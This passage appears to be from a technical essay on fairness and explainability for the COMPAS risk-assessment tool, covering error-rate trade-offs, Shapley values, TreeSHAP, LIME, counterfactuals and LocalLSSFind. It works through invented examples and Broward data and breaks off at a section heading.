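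A gap in false positive rates is therefore poor evidence, taken alone, that a tool treats ethnicity improperly. Any tool with equal predictive values and similar false negative rates would show such a gap in Broward. But the mathematics doesn't determine how many people are misclassified. If better information raised the PPV for Black defendants from 63 to 75 per cent and the false negative rate stayed at 28 per cent, their false positive rate would fall from 45 to about 25 per cent. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* likewise argues that fewer false positives need not mean more false negatives, and reports results consistent with this. The conflict between the measures is inevitable, but people have sometimes used that word as if it described the error rates of COMPAS itself.

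### Which measure matters, and to whom

Judges have a strong reason to want a given score to correspond to similar reoffending rates across ethnic groups. If the rates differed widely, a judge who wanted accurate estimates would have to read the same score differently according to the defendant's ethnicity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that among people with a general score of 7, 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, as measured by new arrests.

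Equalising the error rates usually means using different cut-offs for different groups. Chouldechova tried reinterpreting the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the predictive value stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants and rose to 69 per cent for Black defendants. A higher-risk label would then mean more risk for a Black defendant than for a white one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider it a breach of equal treatment to deliberately score equally risky people differently. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) also objects on practical grounds that, in the Broward data, imposing such constraints on release decisions could greatly reduce public safety.

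The false positive rate also depends on whom police arrest. Suppose police in Broward had arrested another 1,000 Black residents on trivial charges, COMPAS had rated them all low risk, and none had been arrested again. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45 to 29 per cent, and the tool would have looked fairer, without a change in anyone else's score.

Yet none of this helps a person whom COMPAS labels higher risk but who would not have reoffended. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that balance for the negative class is appealing because such people have done nothing to warrant higher scores than their counterparts in another group. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro told ProPublica that when error rates are unequal, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

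Chouldechova calculated how these differences in error rates could affect penalties. If a higher-risk label brings a fixed extra penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants with no new arrest is that extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants in this group would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants (30 × 0.214). Among defendants who do have a new arrest, the difference in false negative rates would mean an average of 5.9 more days for Black defendants. Long criminal records don't explain the whole gap in false positive rates, because Chouldechova also found one among people with few or no priors and among those facing only a misdemeanour charge.

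If a high score leads to drug treatment or help with finding work, the people who lose out are instead those labelled low-risk who needed the help. White reoffenders are more likely than Black reoffenders to be in that group. The moral weight of an error rate therefore depends on what officials do with the label.

Northpointe's defence relies on equal predictive values, but values that are equal for two large groups may differ between subgroups within them. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds a higher predictive value among Black men under 25 than among white defendants as a whole, and a lower one among white women under 25 or over 45 than among all defendants with a higher-risk label. Predictive value also differs by sex in ProPublica's figures, where 61 per cent of men whom COMPAS rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 48 per cent of women. If the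 test of fairness is that a score means the same for every group, Broward's scoring of women is a greater concern than the comparison between Black and white defendants.

Predictive values also change with the re-arrest rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates a predictive value of 47 per cent for the violent score in a Broward sample where 17.3 per cent of people had a new violent arrest. If the rate were 2 per cent, which is closer to the usual rate of violent felony re-arrest before trial, the same tool would have a predictive value of 8 per cent, and officials would have to detain 12 or 13 people to prevent one offence.

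In the same work's Broward data, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, but 2.9 times the false positive rate on the violent score. This fits the work's theorem that when one group is under closer surveillance, false positives rise faster than the number of recorded factors. The comparison only illustrates the theorem and doesn't establish that surveillance caused the gap.

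Both sides use arrests to measure reoffending, but Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. If policing explains part of the difference between the recorded reoffending rates of 51 and 39 per cent, it also explains part of the conflict between the measures. Equal predictive values would then not necessarily mean that people in both groups are equally likely to commit a new offence.

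For the general score, Northpointe was largely right that officials could read a COMPAS label in much the same way for Black and white defendants. ProPublica was right that the label's mistakes would harm Black defendants more wherever officials used it to detain people. The arithmetic predicts this harm, but that is no reason to accept it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who defend scores that mean the same thing for each group, draw a similar conclusion. They suggest making the errors less harmful, for instance by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring so that a wrong label doesn't put anyone in jail.

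### What an error rate leaves unexplained

The 805 Black defendants with a higher-risk label and no new arrest may include a 20-year-old man with no prior offences and a 45-year-old man with a dozen. Age might account for most of the younger man's score and criminal history for most of the older man's, while a third person might have scored 5 rather than 4 because of an interview answer about work. All three would count equally towards the 44.8 per cent. Every figure in the two tables would be the same if COMPAS had assigned the same labels using a different calculation.

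To learn why a defendant got an 8, someone has to examine how the score changes with his age, his prior offences and the other facts about him. His group's false positive rate can't explain his individual score. A rate of 44.8 per cent doesn't mean that ethnicity added anything to his score, or that his label has a 44.8 per cent chance of being wrong.

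## Dividing one person's predicted risk among age, priors and other features

Most researchers explain a surrogate's predictions with additive attribution, which assigns each feature an amount so that the amounts add up exactly to the gap between a defendant's prediction and the average for a reference group. The usual rule for dividing the gap comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to share a joint payoff among the players who produced it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is a weighted average of the extra profit that person brings, taken over all the groups of colleagues who might already be there. In a model, the features correspond to the employees and the prediction to the profit. *A Unified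 Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularised this way of explaining models under the name SHAP.

### An example with two features

Suppose a surrogate model predicts the chance of a higher-risk label from only two facts, whether a person is young and whether he has many priors. The data cover 100 people, and all the numbers here are invented.

| | Few priors | Many priors |
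|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.32 (18 people) | 0.84 (2 people) |
| Older | 0.28 (57 people) | 0.29 (23 people) |

The defendant is young and has many priors, so his prediction is 0.84. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a reference group. Here it is all 100 people, whose average prediction is 0.30.
2. Reveal only his age. Keep him young, give him each of the 100 people's priors in turn, and average the predictions. Since 25 people have many priors and 75 have few, the result is 0.45.
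3. Reveal only his priors. Keep those and give him each person's age in turn. With 20 young people and 80 older ones, the average is 0.40.
4. Reveal both, which gives 0.84.
5. Average each feature's added effect over the two possible orders.

If age comes first, it adds 0.15 and priors then add 0.39. If priors come first, they add 0.10 and age then adds 0.44. The average contribution of age is therefore (0.15 + 0.44)/2 = 0.295, and that of priors is (0.39 + 0.10)/2 = 0.245. Together they sum to 0.54, the difference between 0.30 and 0.84.

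With a single order, priors would count for either 0.39 or 0.10, depending on an arbitrary choice. An older method for decision trees uses a single order, the order of the tree's questions. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) showed that this method can give a feature less credit after a change that makes the model depend on that feature more.

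### The general formula

For a model with *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]*

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when only the features in *S* are known, so the second bracket is the change in that average when feature *i* is also known. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* in a random order. The five features in the usual surrogate for COMPAS can be ordered in 120 ways, but only 16 different sets can come before age. The empty set has a weight of 1/5, each of the four single features 1/20, each of the six pairs 1/30, each of the four triples 1/20, and the full set of four 1/5.

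Shapley proved that this is the only formula with all of these properties:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features receive equal credit.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The attributions for a random forest are therefore the averages of those for its trees.

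*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof. Any set of values *v*(*S*) breaks down into simple components, each of which appears only when all the features in a particular group are known. By the dummy property, features outside the group get none of it. Symmetry and efficiency require the features inside the group to share the component equally, and linearity allows the shares from all the components to be added.

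The proof determines how to divide the prediction once the values *v*(*S*) are given, but not how to calculate those values. Most of the disagreement about Shapley explanations is about that calculation.

### What the two attributions hide

In the example, age by itself adds 0.15 to the average and priors by themselves add 0.10. The rest of the gap appears only when both are known:

*interaction = 0.84 − 0.45 − 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.29*

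The Shapley values split this equally, 0.145 to each feature, which is how age reaches 0.295 and priors 0.245. More than half of the gap comes from the combination, but a reader who sees only the two attributions would probably take them for separate contributions of similar size. Quite different models produce the same pair of numbers:

| How age and priors combine | Average | Age known | Priors known | Both known | Interaction |
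|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They reinforce each other (the example) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.84 | +0.29 |
| They add up separately | 0.30 | 0.595 | 0.545 | 0.84 | 0 |
| They overlap | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 | −0.31 |

The attributions are 0.295 for age and 0.245 for priors in every row. If the defendant's lawyer shows that the priors belong to someone else, and the defendant's true record is unknown, the prediction has to rely on age alone. It then falls from 0.84 to 0.45 if the features reinforce each other, but only to 0.75 if they overlap. Subtracting the attribution for priors from 0.84 gives 0.595, which is correct only if the effects of age and priors add without interacting.

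One remedy is to report the interaction separately, as Lundberg and colleagues proposed with "SHAP interaction values". In the example, these values assign 0.15 to age alone and 0.10 to priors alone, and list the interaction as two halves of 0.145. With more than two features, the method averages each pair's interaction over the sets of other features that might already be known.

The equal split has some intuitive support. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people recruited online a model in which a patient's risk of a disease was high only with both a fever and a cough, and told them that these symptoms had raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80. Asked to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, participants most often chose 30 each. But the two symptoms played identical roles in that model, so the study doesn't show that people would divide an interaction equally between a man's age, which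 he can't control, and his criminal record.

### What the numbers measure

Each attribution is in the units of the model's output, which here is the predicted chance of a higher-risk label. The 0.245 for priors therefore accounts for 24.5 percentage points of that chance. It doesn't mean the man's record makes him 24.5 points more likely to offend or be arrested.

The units of the attributions depend on what the surrogate predicts. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, trained a random forest to predict the violent score and obtained an average prediction of 3.69. For a defendant with a predicted score of 8, the attributions would divide the 4.31-point difference from that average, measured on the ten-point scale. Explanations of models that predict a label often use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the label applies and the chance that it doesn't, so an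 attribution of 0.5 does not mean a change of 50 percentage points.

An attribution can be causal in a narrow sense. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat a program's inputs as causes of its output, because changing an input can change the output. They distinguish this from cause and effect in the world.

### How the reference group changes the answer

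The example compares the defendant with all 100 people. A different reference group would leave his prediction at 0.84 but change how much is attributed to age and priors. If he were compared with only the 20 young people, whose average prediction is 0.37, age would receive nothing because everyone in the group shares it, and priors would receive the whole gap of 0.47. If he were compared with only the 25 people who have many priors, whose average prediction is 0.33, priors would receive nothing and age would receive 0.51.

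Comparing this man with the whole group helps explain why his prediction is higher than most people's, while comparing him with the young group helps explain why it is higher than that of others his age. Watson argues that the person who wants the explanation should determine the comparison, and has developed a version of Shapley values based on that idea. In practice, the comparison is usually the software's default, and many readers never learn what it was.

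Some methods use a single baseline instead of a group, often with every feature set to zero. The results can then depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. Chen and colleagues give an example of two equivalent models, one that records male as 0 and another that records it as 1. With an all-zero baseline, being male receives no credit in the first model and −10 in the second. Similarly, if a COMPAS surrogate recorded Black defendants as 0, its explanations would give ethnicity no credit for any Black defendant, however much the model used ethnicity. Averaging over real people instead avoids this problem.

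### When age and priors are correlated

Step 2 of the example paired the defendant's youth with everyone's priors, including those of older people. A quarter of the resulting combinations were young people with many priors, although only 2 of the 20 young people in the data had many. This is the marginal approach, which fills in unknown features from the whole reference group, regardless of what is already known about the person.

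The conditional approach fills in the unknown features only from people who match on the known ones. If only the defendant's age is known, it averages over the 20 young people, using their actual priors, which gives 0.37 instead of 0.45. If only his priors are known, it averages over the 25 people with many priors, which gives 0.33 instead of 0.40. Because both averages fall by similar amounts, the attributions are almost unchanged, at 0.289 for age and 0.251 for priors, but the interaction rises from 0.29 to 0.43.

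Critics of the marginal approach object that it uses unrealistic combinations of feature values. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give the example of a defendant with the youngest age in the data and the most prior arrests. A model has few or no similar cases to learn from, so its prediction for such a person is unreliable, but the marginal approach still includes that prediction in the average. Mase and colleagues' method, cohort Shapley, uses only real people's records.

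The conditional approach has a different drawback, which is that it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Suppose a surrogate looks only at priors and predicts 0.80 for people with many and 0.20 for people with few. Half the people in the data are Black and half are white. Many priors appear in the records of 60 per cent of the Black defendants and 40 per cent of the white defendants, so the average prediction is 0.50. For a Black defendant with many priors, the two approaches give:

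| | Ethnicity known | Priors known | Both known | Credit to ethnicity | Credit to priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Under the conditional approach, learning that he is Black raises the expected prediction to 0.56, because it makes it more likely that he has many priors. Ethnicity receives half of that rise, even though changing anyone's recorded ethnicity would not change their prediction. This doesn't contradict the dummy property, which applies to the values *v*(*S*), not to the model.

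Janzing and colleagues regard such credit as a mistake and recommend the marginal approach. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) supports them when the aim is to explain the model. In its test on loan applications, changing the features ranked highest by marginal values reduced the predicted risk of default far more than changing those ranked highest by conditional values. However, Chen and colleagues note that spreading credit among correlated features may help to detect a model that relies indirectly on a protected characteristic.

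The marginal approach is the better test of whether a COMPAS surrogate uses recorded ethnicity. A conditional attribution may show that ethnicity is associated with the prediction, but it can't separate direct use of the label from correlation with age or priors. It is also harder to calculate. Few of the 3,373 people in the usual sample match a given defendant on exact age, number of priors and everything else, so researchers have to estimate the values of the missing features. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found the conditional version highly sensitive to sparse data.

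People can find an explanation clear even when it uses unrealistic combinations of features. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the best clarity ratings to a version that draws each unknown feature independently of all the others, which produces even more impossible combinations than the marginal approach.

### TreeSHAP

Each extra feature doubles the number of feature sets in the Shapley formula. Five features have 32 sets, but 30 have more than a billion. TreeSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and colleagues, avoids calculating each set separately for decision trees and forests by tracking all the sets at once as it moves down each tree. They reported explaining a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

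The original version, now called path-dependent TreeSHAP, follows the person's usual branch when a question concerns a known feature. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. This is a fast approximation to the conditional approach, but the result depends on the order of the questions. In the invented example, two trees could make the same four predictions, one starting with age and the other with priors. Path-dependent TreeSHAP would give age 0.256 and priors 0.284 for the tree that starts with age, but 0.328 and 0.212 for the other, so the feature with the larger attribution would change.

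A second version of TreeSHAP uses the marginal approach and doesn't have this problem, but it takes longer with a large reference group. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, say the path-dependent version is the most widely used because it is efficient. But according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP default to the marginal version. Readers therefore can't be sure what the attributions mean if a study reports only that it used TreeSHAP.

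### LIME and counterfactual explanations

Shapley values compare a defendant with a reference group, so they don't directly show how a small change to his record would affect his predicted risk. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), comes closer to showing this. It generates many variations on one person's data, obtains the model's prediction for each, and gives the most weight to those closest to the original. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to these predictions, and the linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

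For a man of 24 with four priors, a LIME-style fit to his age and priors might show that each additional prior raises the prediction by about 5 points and each additional year of age lowers it by 3. A feature's Shapley value can be very different from its slope in this fit. If a surrogate treats everyone under 25 alike, the man's youth may account for much of the difference between his prediction and the average, even though being a year younger would not change his prediction.

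LIME assumes that a straight line describes the model well near the person. A forest's predictions change in jumps, so the fitted slope may average flat stretches and sudden steps. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may fail where the model is highly non-linear, and suggest measuring how well it fits. LIME's numbers also may not add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression produces Shapley values when the variations are weighted in a particular way, but LIME uses different weights, chosen by rule of thumb.

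A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have led to a different result, without dividing the prediction among the features. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. They propose that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

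In the invented example, suppose that a prediction above 0.50 means a higher-risk label. The young defendant's prediction would have been 0.32 with few priors, or 0.29 if he had been older with the same record, so either change alone would have given him a low-risk label. The attributions could mislead a reader into thinking that neither change is enough, because subtracting either attribution from 0.84 leaves more than 0.50.

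This makes counterfactuals useful for contesting a score. If the data link a defendant to someone else's criminal record, a counterfactual can show whether correcting the error would change the surrogate's label. Only running COMPAS again would show whether the correction changes the real score.

Counterfactuals are less helpful to a defendant who wants a lower score in future. He can't make himself older or erase a correct record, and the things he might be able to change, such as his work or education, are missing from the public data. There may also be several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues generally favour the smallest change that alters the result, but someone has to decide whether being three years older is a smaller change than having one prior fewer. Wachter and colleagues also suggest giving people several alternatives. Watson objects that a long list is hard to understand,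 and proposes using Shapley values to summarise it.

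## Explaining one person through the decision paths of a random forest

Anyone who can run a model can calculate Shapley values, LIME fits and counterfactuals from its predictions alone. A random forest can also be inspected from the inside, where each defendant follows one route through the questions of each tree. Vuk and colleagues use these routes in LocalLSSFind, a method they first posted in December 2025 and revised in June 2026. It searches for features that keep appearing together on one person's routes. If most of a man's routes include both his youth and his long record, the combination probably matters for his prediction. The method ranks features and combinations, but doesn't divide the predicted risk into percentage points as Shapley values do.

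### Signed features

Each step on a decision path combines a feature with a direction, because a question such as "is this person 25 or younger?" has two possible answers. Vuk and colleagues call this pair a signed feature. For a 23-year-old man, this step would be "low age". The sign shows which side of the cut-off he is on, but not whether that raised or lowered his predicted risk.

If a route contains several questions about age, only the first counts. A question must also separate people well enough, which the method judges by the fall in impurity. Impurity is the variance of the outcomes among the training cases that reach a given point in the tree. For a yes-or-no label it equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of those cases labelled higher risk. The fall in impurity is

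*(share of cases before the question × their impurity) − (share in left branch × its impurity) − (share in right branch × its impurity)*

with all shares taken from the whole training set. A question counts only if this fall is at least a chosen threshold, *ε*. Questions deep in a tree concern few people, so they seldom pass.

LocalLSSFind then calculates two measures for any set of signed features:

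- The global measure is the probability of finding the whole set on a random route through a random tree, with a coin toss deciding the direction at each question. A route with *d* questions has a probability of 1/2^*d*, however many people actually follow it.
- The local measure is the share of trees in which the whole set lies on this person's own route.

For ranking, Vuk and colleagues multiply the two:

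*importance = 2^(number of features in the set) × global measure × local measure*

The first factor makes sets of different sizes comparable. Coin tosses produce a particular pair of directions at most a quarter of the time and a particular triple at most an eighth, so the factor scales the maximum to 1 for every set size.

### Tracing a small tree

Suppose the chance of a higher-risk label is 0.8 for people aged 25 or under with more than two priors, and 0.2 for everyone else. A tree trained on 100 invented people splits them first by age, then splits the younger people by priors and the older ones by charge.

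| Route | People | Labelled higher risk | Coin-toss probability | Signed features that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or under, more than two priors | 20 | 16 | 1/4 | low age, high priors |
| 25 or under, two priors or fewer | 20 | 4 | 1/4 | low age, low priors |
| Over 25, felony | 30 | 7 | 1/4 | high age |
| Over 25, misdemeanour | 30 | 5 | 1/4 | high age |

Of the 100 people, 32 have a higher-risk label, so the impurity at the top is 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.2176. The age question reduces it to 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.196, a fall of 0.0216. The priors question reduces impurity by 0.036, but the charge question reduces it by only 0.0007. The charge is excluded because this reduction is smaller than *ε*, which is set at 0.001.

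A man of 23 with four priors takes the first route. His combination of low age and high priors has a coin-toss probability of 1/4, and multiplying this by 4 gives the maximum of 1. But low age with low priors also gets a 1, although it has no effect in this example, so a single tree isn't enough to tell the two combinations apart.

A second tree may split first on prior offences if age isn't among the few features randomly drawn for that split. Everyone with two priors or fewer then has the same 0.2 chance, regardless of their other features. The tree splits the rest by age.

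| Signed pair | First tree | Second tree | Average × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low age, high priors | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Low age, low priors | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| High age, high priors | 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| High age, low priors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the combination that matters appears in both trees. It lies on the young man's route in both, so its local measure and its importance for him are both 1. For a man of 45 with ten priors, its importance is 0. The combination of high age and high priors lies on his route only in the second tree, so its importance for him is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

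Vuk and colleagues score a feature by taking the best scaled global measure of any feature set that contains it and multiplying that by the share of the person's decision paths on which the feature appears. High priors scores 1 for the 23-year-old man and 0.5 for the 45-year-old, even though the older man's chance would be 0.2 with any number of priors. A middling score can therefore result from the order in which the trees test the features.

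### What the theorem guarantees

The invented example follows a simple formula, in which the bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise:

*chance of a higher-risk label = 0.2 + 0.6 × [age ≤ 25 and priors > 2]*

Behr, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Boolean Interaction Recovery from Tree Ensemble obtained via Random Forests*, studied models of this type, which they call "locally spiky sparse". In these models, the outcome is a constant plus a weighted sum of threshold rules. They had biology in mind, where a process may start only once several molecules have passed certain levels. They proved that, with enough data, the global measure reaches its maximum only for sets made up of one or more complete rules. Vuk and colleagues added the local measure to find which rules apply to one person.

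The method keeps the smallest sets whose scaled global measure is close to 1, then discards those whose local measure isn't also close to 1. According to the main theorem, if the thresholds are small enough, the probability that the remaining list exactly matches the rules that apply to this person, including the directions, approaches 1 as the training data grow. A second theorem gives the same guarantee for single signed features.

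The guarantee covers only the list of rules that apply. It doesn't cover how much each rule adds, so a rule worth 5 percentage points and one worth 60 could both end up with measures near 1. It also doesn't cover the ranking of rules by importance, which is what Vuk and colleagues report for COMPAS.

Identifying interactions requires a model of this kind because what counts as an interaction depends on the model. If being young doubles someone's risk and a long record triples it, the two interact when risk is measured as a probability, but their effects add up on a logarithmic scale. Here, the threshold rules determine which combinations count as interactions.

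The proof also requires independent features, each spread uniformly over its range, and rules that share no features. The outcome must be bounded, and only a limited number of features can affect it. The forest must also meet certain conditions, including one on how many features are available at each question.

### Which assumptions the COMPAS data break

The assumption that features are uniformly distributed matters least. Behr and colleagues point out that a tree depends only on the order of a feature's values, so the features need only be independent and have continuous distributions. The Broward data don't meet even this weaker condition, because ethnicity, sex and charge have two values each and priors are whole numbers.

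The features are also not independent, if only because older people have had more time to acquire a record. This may not matter much, because *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* reports no high correlations among the same five features, and Behr and colleagues found in simulations that the global version of the method still works when features are weakly correlated.

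Overlapping interactions are a bigger problem. The surrogate in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects* was trained on the same 3,373 people, though it is a support vector machine rather than a forest. In it, ethnicity, sex and charge each interact with both age and priors, so the same features would have to belong to several rules. Behr and colleagues show with a two-feature example that the true rules may then not be unique. In terms of age and priors, one model adds a point for young people with few priors and for older people with many. Another starts a point higher and subtracts one for young people with many priors and for older people with few. The two models have opposite rules but make identical predictions, so training a forest on the data cannot establish which rules are correct. Behr and colleagues warn that this can produce both false discoveries and missed ones.

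The threshold rules are doubtful because, in Northpointe's published formula for the violent score, each extra year of age lowers the raw score slightly. A few cut-offs can only approximate this gradual decline, whether or not COMPAS combines age with prior offences.

The theorem can't apply to interactions in these data because of its condition on the forest. The number of features considered at each question must be larger than the number that matter and smaller than the number that don't. An interaction involves at least two of the five features, which leaves at most three irrelevant ones, and no whole number lies strictly between two and three. Vuk and colleagues' forests considered two or three features at a time, so they didn't meet the condition. The interactions that LocalLSSFind finds therefore need support from elsewhere.

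### The simulated comparison with TreeSHAP

Vuk and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 20 independent, uniform features and an outcome determined by one or two threshold rules plus random noise. Each rule applied to about half of the test cases. They trained forests of 500 trees, ranked the candidate combinations for each test case, and checked whether the top ten included every rule that applied to that case. The results below are for two rules, with noise as strong as the signal.

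| Training cases | Features per rule | Global measure alone | Global × local | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 40.5% | 62.2% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 16.3% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 58.2% | 69.5% | 0.0% |

Adding the local measure usually helped or made little difference. It made results worse with 1,000 cases and four-feature rules, because few training cases share such a long decision path with the person being explained.

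TreeSHAP almost never succeeded. Its best result in any setting was 21 per cent, although it had the easier task of finding the right features without their directions. This looks like a crushing defeat, but much of it follows from how the test defines success. Consider a single rule with two conditions, each of which holds for 71 per cent of people, so that the rule applies to half of them. The outcome is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if not. The formula from the previous section (both known, minus each one known, plus the average) gives these Shapley interactions:

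| Conditions that hold | Average | First known | Second known | Both known | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | +0.09 |
| Only the first | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |

The interaction is smallest for the people to whom the rule applies. Shapley values explain why a prediction differs from the average, and a person's prediction can be low because a rule doesn't apply to them. The simulation counts only the rules that do apply, which are the ones Vuk and colleagues designed LocalLSSFind to find.

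LocalLSSFind and TreeSHAP start from different ideas of what matters, as the paper acknowledges. The simulations are good evidence that LocalLSSFind recovers threshold rules when they exist, and they give reason not to read large Shapley interactions as a list of such rules. They don't establish that LocalLSSFind describes a COMPAS surrogate better than TreeSHAP does, because nobody knows whether threshold rules produced the scores.

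### The COMPAS forest

For the COMPAS example, Vuk and colleagues trained forests of 500 trees on the 3,373 Black and white defendants. The forests predicted whether a defendant's violent score was high or low from five features, including recorded ethnicity. Vuk and colleagues followed ProPublica's preparation of the data, so they probably also used its cut-off, which counts a decile of 5 or more as "high".

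They divided the people into ten parts and explained each part with a forest trained on the other nine, so no one's explanation comes from a forest trained on that person's label. The ROC-AUC was about 0.82, which is fairly close agreement with COMPAS for a model with none of the interview answers, but the forests still get many individual scores wrong.

A standard measure of a feature's importance adds up the falls in impurity from all the questions about it:

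| Feature | Importance | Share of total | Corrected importance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 202.50 | 44% | 0.0721 | 50% |
| Age | 196.57 | 43% | 0.0655 | 46% |
| Ethnicity | 40.12 | 9% | 0.0045 | 3% |
| Charge | 9.05 | 2% | 0.0006 | 0.4% |
| Sex | 8.26 | 2% | 0.0009 | 0.6% |

The corrected figures adjust for a known bias. A tree can split age and priors at many cut-offs but a two-valued feature at only one, so age and priors have more chances to look useful by accident. If this bias explained their lead, the correction should have narrowed it. Vuk and colleagues found little change overall, and the share for ethnicity fell by about two thirds. They also added a little random noise to the two-valued features to create more possible cut-offs, but the importance of those features did not rise significantly.

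LocalLSSFind's own global scores showed a similar pattern. The two directions of each feature scored almost the same, though low age scored slightly higher than high age, and Black slightly higher than white. Among pairs of features, the combinations of age and priors scored highest.

The choice of *ε* could affect the weaker features most, since their questions are most likely to fall below it. The revised version uses 0.001 for the COMPAS forest and gives the results for 0.01 in an appendix.

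### Two people with the same prediction

Vuk and colleagues chose two defendants to show how explanations can differ. One was a 23-year-old white man with four prior offences, and the other was a 35-year-old Black woman with thirteen. Both faced a felony charge, and the forest gave both a probability of 84 per cent.

That figure is the predicted chance that COMPAS would give the person a high violent score, not the chance that the person will commit a violent offence or any other offence. Even among people COMPAS labelled as higher risk for violence, police arrested only about a fifth for a new violent offence within two years. COMPAS had already scored both defendants, and either could have received a low score despite the 84 per cent prediction.

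For the man, low age and high priors both scored as important. Four priors is a moderate to low number in this population, so they are unlikely to have produced such a high prediction by themselves. In the scores for pairs, the combination of low age and high priors also ranked high for him, and Vuk and colleagues conclude that this combination contributed most to his prediction.

"High priors" means only that he was above the cut-off in the first question about priors on his path through a tree, and that cut-off may have been two in one tree and three in another. LocalLSSFind reports the direction but not the cut-off, so a reader can't tell how many fewer priors would have put him on the other side.

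For the woman, the number of priors stood out most. None of the four combinations of age and priors was especially important, so Vuk and colleagues attribute her prediction mainly to her record, which is long for this dataset. That seems plausible, but her age may still have mattered. If 35 falls above the age cut-off in some trees and below it in others, her decision paths will be split between "low age" and "high age", and neither age group's combination with priors will score highly.

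According to Vuk and colleagues, her ethnicity also had a substantial effect on her score compared with other people's. They base this on an importance score, which shows that her routes through the forest often included questions about ethnicity and that she was on the Black side of them. It doesn't measure the effect in percentage points, and it can't by itself show that being Black raised her prediction. A more direct test would be to change only the ethnicity in her record and compare the two predictions. The result would still describe the forest rather than COMPAS, which doesn't use ethnicity as an input.

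*Decomposing Global Feature Effects* suggests why ethnicity might stand out for her. In its surrogate, the difference in predicted risk between Black and white defendants was especially large among people who, like her, were over 32 and had longer records. A white woman of 35 with thirteen priors might therefore have an equally large ethnicity score in the opposite direction. The effect of her sex is harder to interpret, because the surrogate gave women a slightly higher average risk than men, whereas in ProPublica's regression women had about half the odds of a higher violent score, after adjusting for age, priors and other factors.

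Two people are too few to show that COMPAS penalises white defendants for being young and Black defendants for their records and their ethnicity. These two differ in age, sex and number of priors as well as ethnicity, and any of those differences could account for the contrast. Vuk and colleagues also chose them as an illustration from 3,373 people, who may well include a young Black man whose age and priors combine in the same way and an older white woman with a long record. Finding a group pattern would require comparing Black and white defendants of similar age and record across the whole sample. The curves that Vuk and colleagues plot by ethnicity are only a start on that comparison.

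## Interpreting the interaction between age and prior offences

Age and prior offences interact in the surrogate that Herbinger and colleagues trained. Its predictions fall quickly with age for people with few priors and slowly for people with many. The closest outside reconstruction of the violent score suggests that COMPAS itself has no such interaction and just adds an amount for age to an amount for criminal history. Both findings can be correct, because the surrogate predicts a high or low label, while the reconstruction concerns the raw score behind it.

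### How GADGET finds interactions

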